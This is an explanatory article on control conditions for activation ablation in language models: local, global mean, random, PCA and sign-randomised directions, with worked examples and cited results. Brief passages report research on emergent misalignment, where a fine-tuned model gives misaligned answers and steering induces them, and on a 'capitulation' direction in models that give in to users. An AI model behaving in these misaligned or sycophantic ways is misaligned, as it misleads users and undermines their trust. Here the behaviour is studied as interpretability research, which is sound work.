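# Local, global mean, random and PCA directions as controls in activation ablation studies

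## The directions being compared and what each control can rule out

An activation ablation study removes one part of a language model's internal state while the model is running and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The behaviour measured here is the model's stance, which is the position it takes towards a claim, a question or a user, such as yes or no, agreement or disagreement.

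An ablation can weaken a model's stance for reasons unrelated to the content of what the researcher removed. A weaker stance therefore doesn't by itself show that the removed part was responsible for it, and researchers use control conditions to test the other explanations.

### The residual stream, contrast pairs and ablation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. An activation, written h, is the contents of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. An activation of D numbers is a point in D-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a vector u of length one. The dot product h·u measures how far h extends along u. Much interpretability research assumes that models represent a concept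 as a direction u, so that h·u is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, built 3,600 pairs of questions, such as "Is chess physically demanding?" and "Is chess a sport?", to ask a model in one conversation. The experimenter writes the model's answer to the first question, Yes in one version of the conversation and No in the other, and then asks the second. The two versions differ in exactly one token, so any difference in the model's computation comes from that token. Armstrong measures the second answer as log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No) and takes the gap between the two versions as the effect of the earlier answer.

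Two inputs that differ in stance, and in as little else as possible, form a contrast pair. Subtracting one activation from the other gives the difference vector of pair i:

d_i = h(Yes version) − h(No version)

Ablating a direction u means replacing the activation h with

h′ = h − (h·u)u

The term (h·u)u is the part of the activation that lies along u. Because u has length one, h′·u = h·u − (h·u)(u·u) = 0, so nothing remains along u, and everything at right angles to u stays as it was. Zero is not always a neutral value, however. If activations on ordinary text usually extend a long way along u, setting that component to zero puts the model in a state it rarely meets. Mean ablation avoids this by substituting a reference value m:

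h′ = h − ((h·u) − m)u

Armstrong sets m to the average of h·u over 100 passages of ordinary text.

Researchers also have to decide where to ablate. If they remove a direction at only one layer, later layers can write the component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives this reason for projecting a single direction out at all 80 layers of a model. The now standard method of ablating at all layers and all token positions comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

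Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, h′ = h + cu. It tests whether adding the direction produces the stance, whereas ablation tests whether the stance depends on the direction. A direction can pass one test and fail the other, so a steering result is only indirect evidence about the effect of ablation.

### The arms of the comparison

A controlled study runs the same items under several conditions, or arms. In the baseline arm the researcher removes nothing, so h′ = h, and measures any drop in the other arms against this result. Repeated baseline runs also show how much the stance varies just because the model samples its words at random. If the measure is a log-odds, the same input gives practically the same number each time, and the noise comes from the choice of questions instead.

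The local direction is the difference vector of a single pair, scaled to length one:

u_i = d_i / ‖d_i‖

For the chess pair, the local direction contains every difference between the model's state after "Yes" and its state after "No". That includes the stance, but may also include the identity of the word "Yes" and anything the model computes about physical effort in chess.

Removing a local direction can succeed by arithmetic alone. If the researcher ablates u_i in both versions of a pair, at the token where they differ, the difference between the versions becomes d_i − (d_i·u_i)u_i, which is zero. The two versions are then identical at that token, so no difference there can affect the second question. Because this holds whatever the direction encodes, Armstrong uses it to check the code. Ablating each question's own direction at the answer token, at every layer, left between −0.003 and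 0.004 of the original effect. Success is not guaranteed in a study that tracks the answer in one version instead of the gap between two, but such a study still takes the direction from the same item on which it tests the removal.

The global mean direction averages over n pairs before scaling:

g = d̄ / ‖d̄‖, where d̄ = (1/n) Σ d_i

Averaging the difference vectors reinforces what the pairs share and tends to cancel what is peculiar to one pair. Armstrong keeps the test pairs out of the average when ablating the mean direction g across many layers, so g cannot contain details of the items used to score the ablation. Each difference vector can then be split into a shared part, (d_i·g)g, and a remainder specific to the question. If removing g weakens the chess answer as much as removing u_i does, a shared stance axis is enough to explain the result, and the study provides no evidence that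 anything particular to the chess pair matters.

A random direction ignores the data altogether:

r = z / ‖z‖, where z is a draw from the normal distribution N(0, I)

In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand. Their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) averages zero, with a spread of about 1/√D for D dimensions, or 0.02 for 2,500 dimensions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0 ± 0.02 between its random directions and its fitted direction in the model Qwen3-4B. The random-direction control tests whether removing any direction at all would disturb the model enough to produce the drop seen after removing the fitted one. The test is weak when the random direction removes much less of the activation than the fitted direction does, which is usually the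 case.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axes along which a set of activations varies most. A study can ablate the first such axis, or draw directions at random from the space that the top k axes span:

p = U_k a / ‖U_k a‖, where the columns of U_k are the top k axes and a is a draw from N(0, I)

The PCA control is included because models rely on some directions much more than others. Armstrong compared g with the first principal component of activations on ordinary text in 19 instruction-tuned models. The closer the two were, the more ablating g at every position raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text (rank correlation 0.73). Ablating a fitted direction can therefore do harm because it overlaps with a direction the model relies on for everything. A random direction has hardly any such overlap, so ablating it will not reveal this harm.

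The choice of activations for the PCA matters a good deal. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran PCA on activations for simple true and false statements and found that the top two components separated the two classes in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B. Such a component could itself be the direction under study, so a drop in the behaviour after ablating it would not be evidence of general damage. PCA on text unrelated to the stance gives a safer control, but the researcher should still check how closely the component aligns with the local direction.

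Some studies add an arm that keeps the recipe for the mean direction and scrambles its labels. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, flip the sign of each pair's difference at random and average again:

s = Σ ε_i d_i / ‖Σ ε_i d_i‖, where each ε_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability

They add the resulting vectors to activations instead of removing them, but the vectors are constructed the same way for an ablation. A sign-randomised direction is made by averaging over the same pairs, but without consistently treating one end as yes and the other as no. It can still point partly along g by chance. Retained alignment is the cosine between a control direction and the direction it is meant to control for, and a control with high retained alignment partly repeats the treatment.

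| Arm | What it preserves in the activation | What it destroys | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Everything | Nothing | Sampling noise |
| Local direction | Everything at right angles to one pair's difference | Whatever separates the two sides of that pair, at the token where it is measured | None: this is the arm under test |
| Global mean direction | Details peculiar to the single example | What the pairs have in common | A stance axis shared by all examples |
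| Random direction | Nearly all structure, including the stance | An arbitrary component | General damage from removing any direction |
| PCA direction, from unrelated text | The stance, except where it overlaps the component | A component along which activations vary most | Damage to the axes of largest variance |
| Sign-randomised direction | The stance, except for retained alignment | A mixture of pair differences with no consistent sign | An artefact of building a direction from these pairs |

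### Why a drop after ablation proves little alone

Suppose removing the local direction reduces the gap in log-odds for "Is chess a sport?" from 2.0 to 0.3. The same drop could occur if the ablation had made the model worse at using anything said earlier in the conversation, or at distinguishing yes from no in general. The drop alone can't tell us which of these explanations is correct, or whether the local direction has a more specific effect.

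In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They removed the directions from which a simple classifier could read a grammatical property, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. For dependency labels, which mark how each word relates to another in the sentence, they removed 738 directions and accuracy fell from 94.12% to 7.05%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.31%, so most of the drop can occur without targeting dependency information, and the drop alone is not strong evidence that the model needs that information.

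Coarse part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on) gave a smaller drop but a more convincing result. Removing their 264 directions lowered accuracy to 61.92%, while removing 264 random directions left it at 89.65%. Without the random controls, this result would have looked like the weaker of the two. These experiments removed hundreds of directions, whereas a stance study commonly removes one. Removing a random direction should therefore do far less general damage in a stance study, but each study has to measure how much less.

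*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) illustrates the consequences of this omission. Moral Foundations Theory sorts moral concerns into six foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and the study fits a direction for each by contrasting moral sentences with matched neutral ones. In OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson projected each direction out of the residual stream at one layer and compared the effect on continuations about that foundation with the effect on continuations about the others, over 48 prompts. The difference, which the paper calls specificity, ran from −0.12 at layer 4 to −0.32 at layer 14. Negative values mean that the ablation impaired continuations about the targeted foundation more.

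The comparison between foundations partly serves as a control, because damage that fell equally on all continuations would give a specificity of zero. But a direction fitted to sentences about care probably has a larger component in prompts about care than in prompts about loyalty. If so, ablating it disturbs the care prompts more, and the size of that disturbance could explain the greater harm. Control directions that removed as much from the same prompts would help test this explanation, but the study has none. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that without a random-direction or similarly matched control, the ablations cannot separate an effect specific to a foundation from the generic effect of projecting out any stable direction. The accompanying steering test also lacks such a control. Its specificity rose from +0.08 at strength 1 to +3.59 at strength 20, but the paper notes that the largest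 effects came at strengths that push activations outside their normal range.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Studies of stance directions make three claims that are easy to confuse. The prediction claim is that the direction predicts the stance, meaning that h·u tends to be higher when the model is about to output "yes". The removal claim is that ablating the direction changes the stance. The content claim is that this change happens because of what the direction encodes.

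A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, can show that the activations contain information about that property, but not that removing the information would affect the model's predictions. Elazar and colleagues detected the start of a phrase in BERT's activations with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the more common label. Yet after they removed that information, BERT predicted words slightly better than before (94.21% against 94.00%), so the model did not use the information, at least from the layer where they removed it onward.

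Marks and Tegmark found a similar gap between probes that classified about equally well. They steered rather than ablated, shifting activations along each probe's direction, and scored how far the model then labelled false statements as true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. On LLaMA-2-13B, with the same training data, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports the same pattern under ablation, using features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate components. The features most aligned with a truth probe shifted the probe's reading a great deal, but they moved the model's True or False answer far less than features the model also used for its output.

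The removal claim is often true, and it needs only a baseline and enough items to rule out noise. A researcher who also wants to make a claim about content uses random, PCA and sign-randomised directions, each of which rules out another reason the stance could have changed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the sequence of tests for grammatical information: the information must be present, removing it must reduce performance, the reduction must be larger than that from removing the same amount of random information, and putting the information back must restore performance.

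Few stance studies attempt anything like that last step, and the BERT results suggest it matters. When Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct part-of-speech labels after the ablation and retrained the later layers, word prediction recovered fully. With dependency labels it recovered only to 73.78%, so the ablation evidently removed more than dependency information.

A direction can also have a larger effect than every control and still encode something other than its label. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors fitted to a behaviour with three kinds of control: vectors of the same length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors matched on how much they changed the model's output on unrelated prompts. The fitted vectors had a mean effect of 0.124, while the effects of all the controls were near zero. The paper takes this as evidence that the effect is specific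 to the fitted direction, but adds that this direction may not be the model's only representation of the behaviour.

The data used to find a direction affect what else it might encode. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their truth direction could equally be a direction for what people commonly believe. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that such directions track how a model's probability is spread over possible answers, rather than the intended concept. If so, the chess direction might track only that Yes has become the more likely word. A random-direction control could not reveal this mistake, because removing a direction that tracks answer probability would have a clearly larger effect than removing a random one. Detecting it requires contrast pairs that separate the stance from the likely answer, for example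 questions where agreeing with the earlier claim requires the answer No.

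## A worked example: why the arms do not remove equal amounts

Every arm except the baseline applies the same formula, h′ = h − (h·u)u, with a different unit vector u. This changes the activation h by a vector of length |h·u|, called the removed length. The removed length depends on the angle between u and h, so two arms can change the activation by very different amounts even though both use unit vectors. With contrast pairs, it also matters how much of the difference between the two versions is removed. If d is the difference between their activations, ablating u removes (d·u)² of the squared difference ‖d‖². A researcher who measures neither quantity may mistake a larger intervention for a more important direction.

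### Local ablation closes the gap by construction

Let m be the midpoint between the two activations of a contrast pair and d their difference. (The letter m stood for a reference value earlier. From here on the reference value is v.) Then

h_yes = m + d/2

h_no = m − d/2

With u = d/‖d‖, the Yes version extends m·u + ‖d‖/2 along u, and the No version m·u − ‖d‖/2. Since (‖d‖/2)u equals d/2, ablation gives

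h_yes′ = m + d/2 − (m·u)u − d/2 = m − (m·u)u

h_no′ = m − d/2 − (m·u)u + d/2 = m − (m·u)u

Both versions end at the same vector. If the two runs differed nowhere else, the gap in log-odds is now exactly zero, because a language model's computation is deterministic until it samples a word.

Replacing both activations with a vector of zeros would also close the gap, but it could ruin the model's answers equally in both versions. The gap can therefore be zero whether or not the model still works.

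The identity holds whatever fixed value v the component is set to, since both versions end at m − (m·u)u + vu. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) states a related result for single neurons, assuming that later components respond linearly. Setting a neuron to a value that doesn't depend on the prompt's class can remove the difference between classes that later components receive from that neuron, but cannot reverse it.

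### When the guarantee fails

The proof requires the ablation to remove the whole difference before it affects any other part of the model. In each layer, attention passes information from the residual streams of earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose the versions differ only in the answer token, and the researcher ablates that token only after layer 10. By then, ten layers of attention have passed information from it to the tokens of the second question, creating differences there that the ablation does not remove. Armstrong ablated at every layer, and the remaining difference was near zero, which confirmed the identity in practice.

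Another option is to edit all tokens at the output of a single layer. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) did this in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* so that no information could flow around the edit. This stops information from getting through via other tokens, but only the component along the removed direction. The difference between the two versions varies by token, so a direction taken from one token will usually miss part of the difference at another. Pairs that differ at several tokens, such as "Yes, it is" and "No, it isn't", already have this problem at the input.

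The position of the ablation within a layer also matters. Attention writes to the residual stream first, then the MLP reads the result and writes again. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of models that give in to a user, therefore projects its direction out at each layer's input, between attention and the MLP, and at the layer's output.

If a researcher ablates only some layers, the others can rebuild the removed component from the orthogonal information that remains. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) fitted difference-of-means directions for 17 concepts and, in three models, ablated every combination of a set of chosen layers. Ablating the most effective single layer still left part of the separation between sentences with and without the concept. Ablating all the chosen layers together was more effective than ablating the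 best single layer for 13 of 16 concepts in Qwen2.5-7B, but for none of 15 in Pythia-6.9B and none of 11 in GPT-2 XL.

Henry suggests one possible reason. Ablating an early layer changes the input to later layers, so a direction computed from the unablated model may no longer fit there. Local directions taken from unablated runs have the same weakness, unless the first ablation has already made the two runs identical.

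### Two pairs in four dimensions

A small example shows how much the other arms remove. Take two contrast pairs with the same midpoint:

m = (10, 0, 0, 0)

d_1 = (0, 3, 4, 0)

d_2 = (0, 3, 0, 4)

The first coordinate represents what all the activations have in common, and the second represents the stance difference that both pairs share. The third is specific to pair 1 and the fourth to pair 2. If pair 1 is the chess question, its third coordinate might represent something about physical effort. The Yes activation of pair 1 is (10, 1.5, 2, 0) and the No activation is (10, −1.5, −2, 0), so their difference d_1 is (0, 3, 4, 0). Its squared length is 3² + 4² = 25, of which 9 comes from the shared stance difference and 16 from the coordinate specific to pair 1.

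The local direction of pair 1 is (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). Its dot product with d_1 is 5, so it removes 5² = 25, the whole difference. The direction of pair 2 is (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8), and its dot product with d_1 is 1.8, so it removes 1.8² = 3.24.

The average of the two differences is (0, 3, 2, 2), whose squared length is 17. Its dot product with d_1 is 9 + 8 = 17. Scaling the average to length one divides that dot product by √17, so ablating it removes 17²/17 = 17.

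With more pairs, each with its own private axis, the private entries in the average shrink towards zero. The average approaches (0, 3, 0, …), and ablating it removes 9.

| Direction ablated | Squared difference removed from pair 1 (of 25) | Difference left in pair 1 | Squared length removed from the Yes activation (of 106.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1's own | 25 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 6.25 |
| Mean of pairs 1 and 2 | 17 | (0, 0, 2, −2) | 4.25 |
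| Mean of very many pairs | 9 | (0, 0, 4, 0) | 2.25 |
| Pair 2's own | 3.24 | (0, 1.92, 4, −1.44) | 0.81 |
| The common state, (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 3, 4, 0) | 100 |

The change in behaviour depends on which coordinates the later layers use, so these amounts alone do not determine it. If the second answer depends only on the shared coordinate, ablating either the local direction or the mean of many pairs reduces the gap from 3 to 0, although the local direction removes 25 and the mean removes only 9. If the second answer depends only on the third coordinate, ablating the local direction reduces the gap from 4 to 0, while ablating the mean of many pairs leaves it at 4.

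The local arm reduces the gap at least as much as any other arm in every such case, because it leaves a gap of zero whatever the model uses. A larger drop under the local direction than under the mean is therefore weak evidence that the local direction is special. The gap that remains after ablating the mean is more informative. If it is large, something peculiar to the pair affects the answer, but that could be the thought of physical effort as easily as a stance specific to chess.

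### Including the scored pair in the mean

The two-pair mean removed 17 because pair 1 helped to build it. With n pairs in the average, including the scored one, the average has 3 on the shared axis and 4/n on each of the n private axes. Its squared length is 9 + 16/n, its dot product with d_1 is the same number, and so ablating it removes

9 + 16/n

If the researcher leaves the scored pair out and averages the other n − 1, the dot product with d_1 is only 9, and the ablation removes

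81 / (9 + 16/(n − 1))

| Pairs available (n) | Removed with the scored pair in the mean | Removed with the scored pair left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 13 | 5.65 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 7.52 |
| 100 | 9.16 | 8.84 |
| Very many | 9 | 9 |

If the global mean includes the scored pair, it contains part of that pair's local direction, so the global arm removes too much. The global direction then looks like a better substitute for the local one than it is, which biases the comparison against any claim that the local direction does more. If a small average leaves the pair out, the private axes of the other pairs dilute the shared axis and the global arm removes too little, which exaggerates the local direction's advantage. With ten pairs, neither version comes close to the true figure of 9. With a hundred, the choice hardly matters in this example, but the private part here is less than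 twice the shared part in squared length, and a larger private part would need more pairs.

In real data, two questions on the same subject may share some of their "private" differences. If the data contain a second question about sport, leaving out only the chess pair keeps part of that pair's third coordinate in the mean, so it is safer to leave out every pair on the same subject.

### Random directions remove almost nothing

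The average share that a random direction removes follows from symmetry. Rotate the axes so that d lies along the first one. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector r add up to 1, and none of the n coordinates is favoured, so each has an average square of 1/n. The average amount removed is therefore

E[(d·r)²] = ‖d‖²/n

A random direction would remove a quarter of the difference on average in four dimensions, but language models have thousands. The average share is 0.024% at n = 4096 and 0.020% at n = 5120, or about 0.006 and 0.005 of the 25 units in pair 1. Even a direction whose cosine is three standard deviations from the average would remove only 0.2%.

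The same holds for the activation as a whole. If the Yes activation of pair 1 sat in a space of 4,096 dimensions, ablating a random direction would remove 0.026 from its squared length on average. Ablating the local direction removes 6.25, about 240 times as much.

Henry compared fitted and random directions for 472 combinations of concept and model, with ten random draws for each. Ablating the fitted direction cut the separation between the two classes of sentence by 66.3% on average, and ablating a random one cut it by 0.07%. The random figure agrees with the arithmetic, since 1/n ranges from 0.020% for models of 5,120 dimensions to 0.195% for models of 512. The median ratio between the fitted and random effects was 2,552, but Henry declines to treat this as an effect size because doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio for arithmetic reasons alone. The control does show that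 removing just any direction isn't enough to destroy the separation.

*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports a smaller imbalance, measured as a share of variance. In five sets of representations, the direction fitted to annotated scores accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance. Random directions averaged 0.049% to 0.259%, and none of the 500 draws reached the fitted direction's share.

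Some studies describe their random control as having "equal norm", meaning it is as long as the fitted vector. Matching the lengths has no effect on ablation, because the formula scales each vector to unit length. For a given activation h, the removed length |h·r| depends only on the angle between h and r. *From Behavior to Mechanism* ablated a random direction "of equal norm" and counted the behaviour in 19 and 23 of 50 test items in two splits of the data, compared with 21 and 23 without ablation. The random ablation changed the text of 42 and 44 of the 50 completions, but one altered word early in a text can change everything after it, so the number of changed texts is a poor measure of how large the disturbance was.

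In steering, by contrast, vectors of equal norm change the activation by equal amounts, since adding either cu or cr changes it by exactly |c|. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used both kinds of control in one study of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 5,120 dimensions. At each of three layers, Nadaf found up to four directions that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. In the steering half, Nadaf added a vector 30% as long as a typical activation to the unmodified model. The fitted vector produced misaligned answers 45.4% of the time and a random vector of the same length produced none, so the size of the change can't explain the result.

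The ablation half is harder to interpret. Nadaf used a model that training on narrow bad advice had made misaligned on unrelated questions. Removing the fitted directions lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 27.9% to 17.7%, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 28.2%. However, removing four random directions removes only about 4/5120, or 0.08%, of the activation's squared length, and removing the fitted ones removes much more. Nadaf acknowledges that this confounds "this direction in particular" with "a direction the model measurably uses", and that the study lacks the control that would separate them.

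### A control with the same removed length

The remedy is to fix the size of the change instead of the size of the vector. The real ablation subtracts (h·u)u, whose length is |h·u|. A matched control subtracts a vector of that length in a random direction:

h′ = h − (h·u)r

The researcher computes h·u separately for every item, layer and token, because the removed length varies with all three. It also helps to remove r's component along u and rescale r to length one. The control then leaves h·u unchanged, so it repeats none of the treatment.

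Strictly, this control is steering by an amount that depends on the item, rather than ablation, because it does not set the component along r to a fixed value. In the example, if the removed length comes from pair 1's local direction and r is (0, 0, 0, 1), the Yes activation becomes (10, 1.5, 2, −2.5) and the No activation becomes (10, −1.5, −2, 2.5). The original difference of (0, 3, 4, 0) remains, and the control adds a difference of 5 along r. If the gap in the model's answers shrinks, a disturbance of this size is enough to interfere with the stance, so the researcher can't attribute all of the drop under local ablation to the local direction.

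There is one remaining mismatch. Ablation shortens the activation (its squared length falls from 106.25 to 100), while the control lengthens it to 112.5. Models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer reads it, so this could matter when the removed part is large. A researcher can avoid it by choosing a random direction at the same angle to h as the fitted one:

r = cos θ · h/‖h‖ + sin θ · w

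Here cos θ = h·u/‖h‖, and w is a random unit vector at right angles to both h and u. Then h·r = h·u, so an ordinary ablation of r removes the same length as ablating u and leaves an activation of the same total length. But r contains a little of h, so the control slightly shrinks every existing component, including stance. In the example, each shrinks by 6.25/106.25, or about 6%.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, show how much such a control can change a conclusion. They worked with image classifiers and replaced the output of a whole block of the network with its average. Their results are therefore not evidence about stance directions, but the same control can be used there too. For each block, they took the change that the real ablation made, shuffled its channels (the individual numbers in the vector) and applied the shuffled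 version at the same place. Shuffling keeps the vector's length but breaks its connection with what the block had computed.

In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating a block reduced accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points over 50,000 images. The shuffled changes reduced it by nearly the same amount, with a 90% interval for the average difference between the two of −0.044 to +0.016 points. Most of the measured damage therefore came from a disturbance of that size in that place. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did, so the method can detect an effect of content when there is one.

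Kousar and Zia's results also give a reason not to rely on a single random draw. For one block, the damage from ten different shuffles had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.08 points, which is sizeable compared with the average effect of 0.34. Shuffling can also put large values into channels where values are normally small, so they checked it against a version that keeps each value in its channel and flips signs at random.

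A control can also remove real content of matched size. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes a target set of sparse autoencoder features, then builds a control set by adding other features in random order until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as long as the target set's. This avoids pushing the model along directions it never uses, but the control features may also affect the behaviour.

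A model can be far more sensitive along some directions than others, so none of these methods guarantees that the two arms disturb its output equally. Matching the arms on KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved, addresses this directly.

### The first principal component may be the common state

Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average activation before finding the axes of largest variation. If the researcher skips that step, the first component is the axis along which the activations extend furthest from zero, which may have little to do with how they differ from each other.

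The four activations in the example (Yes and No for both pairs) all have 10 in the first coordinate and at most 2 in any other. Without centring, the first principal component is exactly (1, 0, 0, 0), the direction of m. Ablating it turns the Yes activation of pair 1 into (0, 1.5, 2, 0) and the No activation into (0, −1.5, −2, 0). This removes everything the four activations had in common, which accounts for 100 of the 106.25 units of squared length in each pair 1 activation, but leaves the difference between Yes and No unchanged. When the next layer rescales what is left to a standard size, that difference becomes about four times as large as it would be without the ablation.

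Real activations also have a common state. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, report that activations after the last layer cluster around a shared direction far from zero, and that ablating a direction which overlaps it damages ordinary text. A PCA arm that ablates such a direction is a demanding test of general damage, but it is badly matched to the local arm because, in the example, it removes 16 times as much squared length. If the model's answers collapsed, that would show that the common state matters, but it would not show whether a disturbance the size of the local ablation does any harm.

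Centring the four activations by subtracting their average, (10, 0, 0, 0), changes the result. Their first principal component becomes (0, 3, 2, 2)/√17, the mean direction of the two pairs, and ablating it removes 17 of the 25 units of difference in pair 1. For the same data, a "PCA control" can therefore be either the common state or the treatment, depending on whether the activations are centred. A study that uses this arm needs to report whether it centred the activations, and the component's cosine with both m and the mean direction.

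### The reference value is a dose

So far the example has set the ablated component to zero, but it could be fixed at another value. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compared fixing a unit at zero with fixing it at its average activity in image classifiers. Using the average did more damage, so they used zero throughout. A likely reason for the difference is that units in such networks output zero whenever their input is negative, so the rest of the network often receives zeros.

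Components of the residual stream have no inherent neutral value. Marshall and colleagues found that setting a component to zero made an RWKV recurrent language model produce nonsense, while setting it to its average over examples without the behaviour gave coherent text.

Ahmad and colleagues put these choices on one scale. They work with single neurons, but the arithmetic is the same for the component of an activation along u. Let a be the value of h·u in the version being run and a′ its value in the other version of the pair. With Δ = a′ − a, setting the component to v amounts to a dose of

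λ(v) = 2(m·u − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of 0 moves the component to the midpoint between the pair's two values, and a dose of −1 gives it the other version's value. Doses below −1 move it past that value.

In the four-dimensional example, m·u is zero for the local direction, so ablation to zero gives a dose of exactly 0. If the direction instead overlapped the common state, with m·u = 4, the component would be 6.5 in the Yes version and 1.5 in the No version. For the Yes version, Δ would be −5, and setting the component to zero would give a dose of 2 × 4/(−5) = −1.6, pushing it beyond No. The No version would get a dose of +1.6, making it more extreme than it was.

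Both versions still end at the same value, so the gap between them still closes. But a researcher who followed only the Yes version might see the stance flip and conclude that removing the stance caused the flip, when the intervention had pushed the model towards the opposite stance.

Mean ablation is safer on average, but the dose still varies from pair to pair. With v = 4, the pair above gets a dose of 0. A pair with components of 4.75 and 4.25 gets −2 in its Yes version, because its midpoint is half a unit above v and its contrast is only half a unit. Ahmad and colleagues found doses of up to 5.1 in absolute value under mean ablation in experiments where four models judged statements true or false. Most of the later components they examined responded roughly in proportion to the dose between −1 and +1, and the response levelled off below −1. Drops measured at unknown doses are therefore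 hard to compare.

Resampling, which replaces the component with its value from a randomly chosen input, spreads the doses further. If the inputs are balanced between the two stances, a donor with the same stance gives a dose near +1 and changes little, while a donor with the opposite stance gives one near −1. The doses average 0, but hardly any single run has a dose of 0. Resampling also breaks the identity for local ablation if the two versions of a pair draw different donors, because the versions no longer end at the same value. Using the average over examples without the behaviour, as Marshall and colleagues do, is more like a deliberate swap. In a study of yes and no, it would give the Yes versions a dose of about −1.

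The choice of v also changes what a matched control has to match. The removed length is now |h·u − v|, and the control becomes

h′ = h − (h·u − v)r

For the Yes version with a component of 6.5, this length is 6.5 if v is zero and 2.5 if v is the midpoint. The size of a control built for one ablation would therefore be off by a factor of 2.6 for the other.

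## A yes or no that carries over to the next question

Armstrong uses local, global mean and random directions in one experiment and also measures how the ablations affect the rest of the model's behaviour. The experiment covers 22 open-weight models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral), with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Nineteen are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests, and the other three are base models without that training.

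### Measuring the carry-over

Armstrong chose 120 entities, 30 each from activities, foods, animals and social groups, and wrote six yes/no questions for each group. Each entity gives 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of different questions, for a total of 3,600. A system prompt tells the model to answer in one word, as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey.

The coupling κ of a pair is the gap in log-odds described earlier, taken as the Yes version minus the No version. A positive coupling means that the first answer pulls the second the same way, and a negative one means that it pushes the second the opposite way. Both are common. Every pair had a positive coupling in Qwen3-0.6B, but only 19% did in Llama-3.1-8B. Positive and negative effects would cancel in a plain average, so Armstrong fits a line through the origin instead. If κ′ is the coupling after an ablation, the slope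 of that line is

share left = Σ κκ′ / Σ κ²

A share of 1 means the ablation left the coupling intact overall, and a share of 0 means it left nothing resembling the original coupling. Pairs with large couplings dominate both sums, so a share of 0.06 doesn't mean every pair lost 94% of its coupling.

A large shift in log-odds can also have little effect on behaviour. In about two-thirds of the test pairs for the instruction-tuned models, the model assigned at least 99% probability to its answer when the second question was asked alone. Changing the first answer moved the probability of Yes by an average of 0.06 to 0.22 in every model except Qwen3-0.6B, where the average was 0.71.

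### The local direction, the shared direction and the remainder

The local direction of a question q comes from d_q, the difference between the model's Yes and No states at the answer token. The conversation stops at that token, so d_q contains nothing about the second question. Removing the part of d_q along the shared direction g leaves the question-specific remainder, e_q. At the model's input, the answer token is represented only by its word embedding, so d_q is the embedding of "Yes" minus the embedding of "No" for every question. The local and shared directions therefore coincide there, and e_q is zero. A remainder develops only as later layers combine the answer with the question, so only an ablation in those layers can distinguish a local direction from a shared one.

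Armstrong divided the entities into three groups of 40 and repeated the experiment on each. Within each group, he used a random half of the entities to compute the shared direction and choose which layers to ablate, and the other half to form the 600 pairs for scoring. The shared direction therefore averages over 120 questions, none about an entity in the test pairs.

The two halves share their wording. "Is golf a sport?" may help build the direction that Armstrong then tests on "Is chess a sport?", so g could contain something specific to that wording. The average covers 24 question templates, so any one probably contributes little. For tests at a single layer, Armstrong used a stricter version, in which the shared direction for a question about chess comes only from questions about foods, animals and social groups.

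### Three ablations in different places

To choose the layers, Armstrong first found where later tokens receive information from the first answer. Adding d_q to the answer token of the No conversation at one layer gives that token its Yes state from that layer on. Adding d_q at the embedding reproduced 0.996 to 1.011 of the coupling. Adding it at later layers reproduced less, because the following tokens had already received information from the No. The readout band runs from the last tested layer where the addition reproduces at least 0.9 of the coupling to the first later one where it reproduces at most 0.1. The band covers layers 15 to 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layers 4 to 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

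| Direction ablated | Tokens | Layers | Share of coupling left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question's own | First answer only | Every layer | −0.003 to 0.004 |
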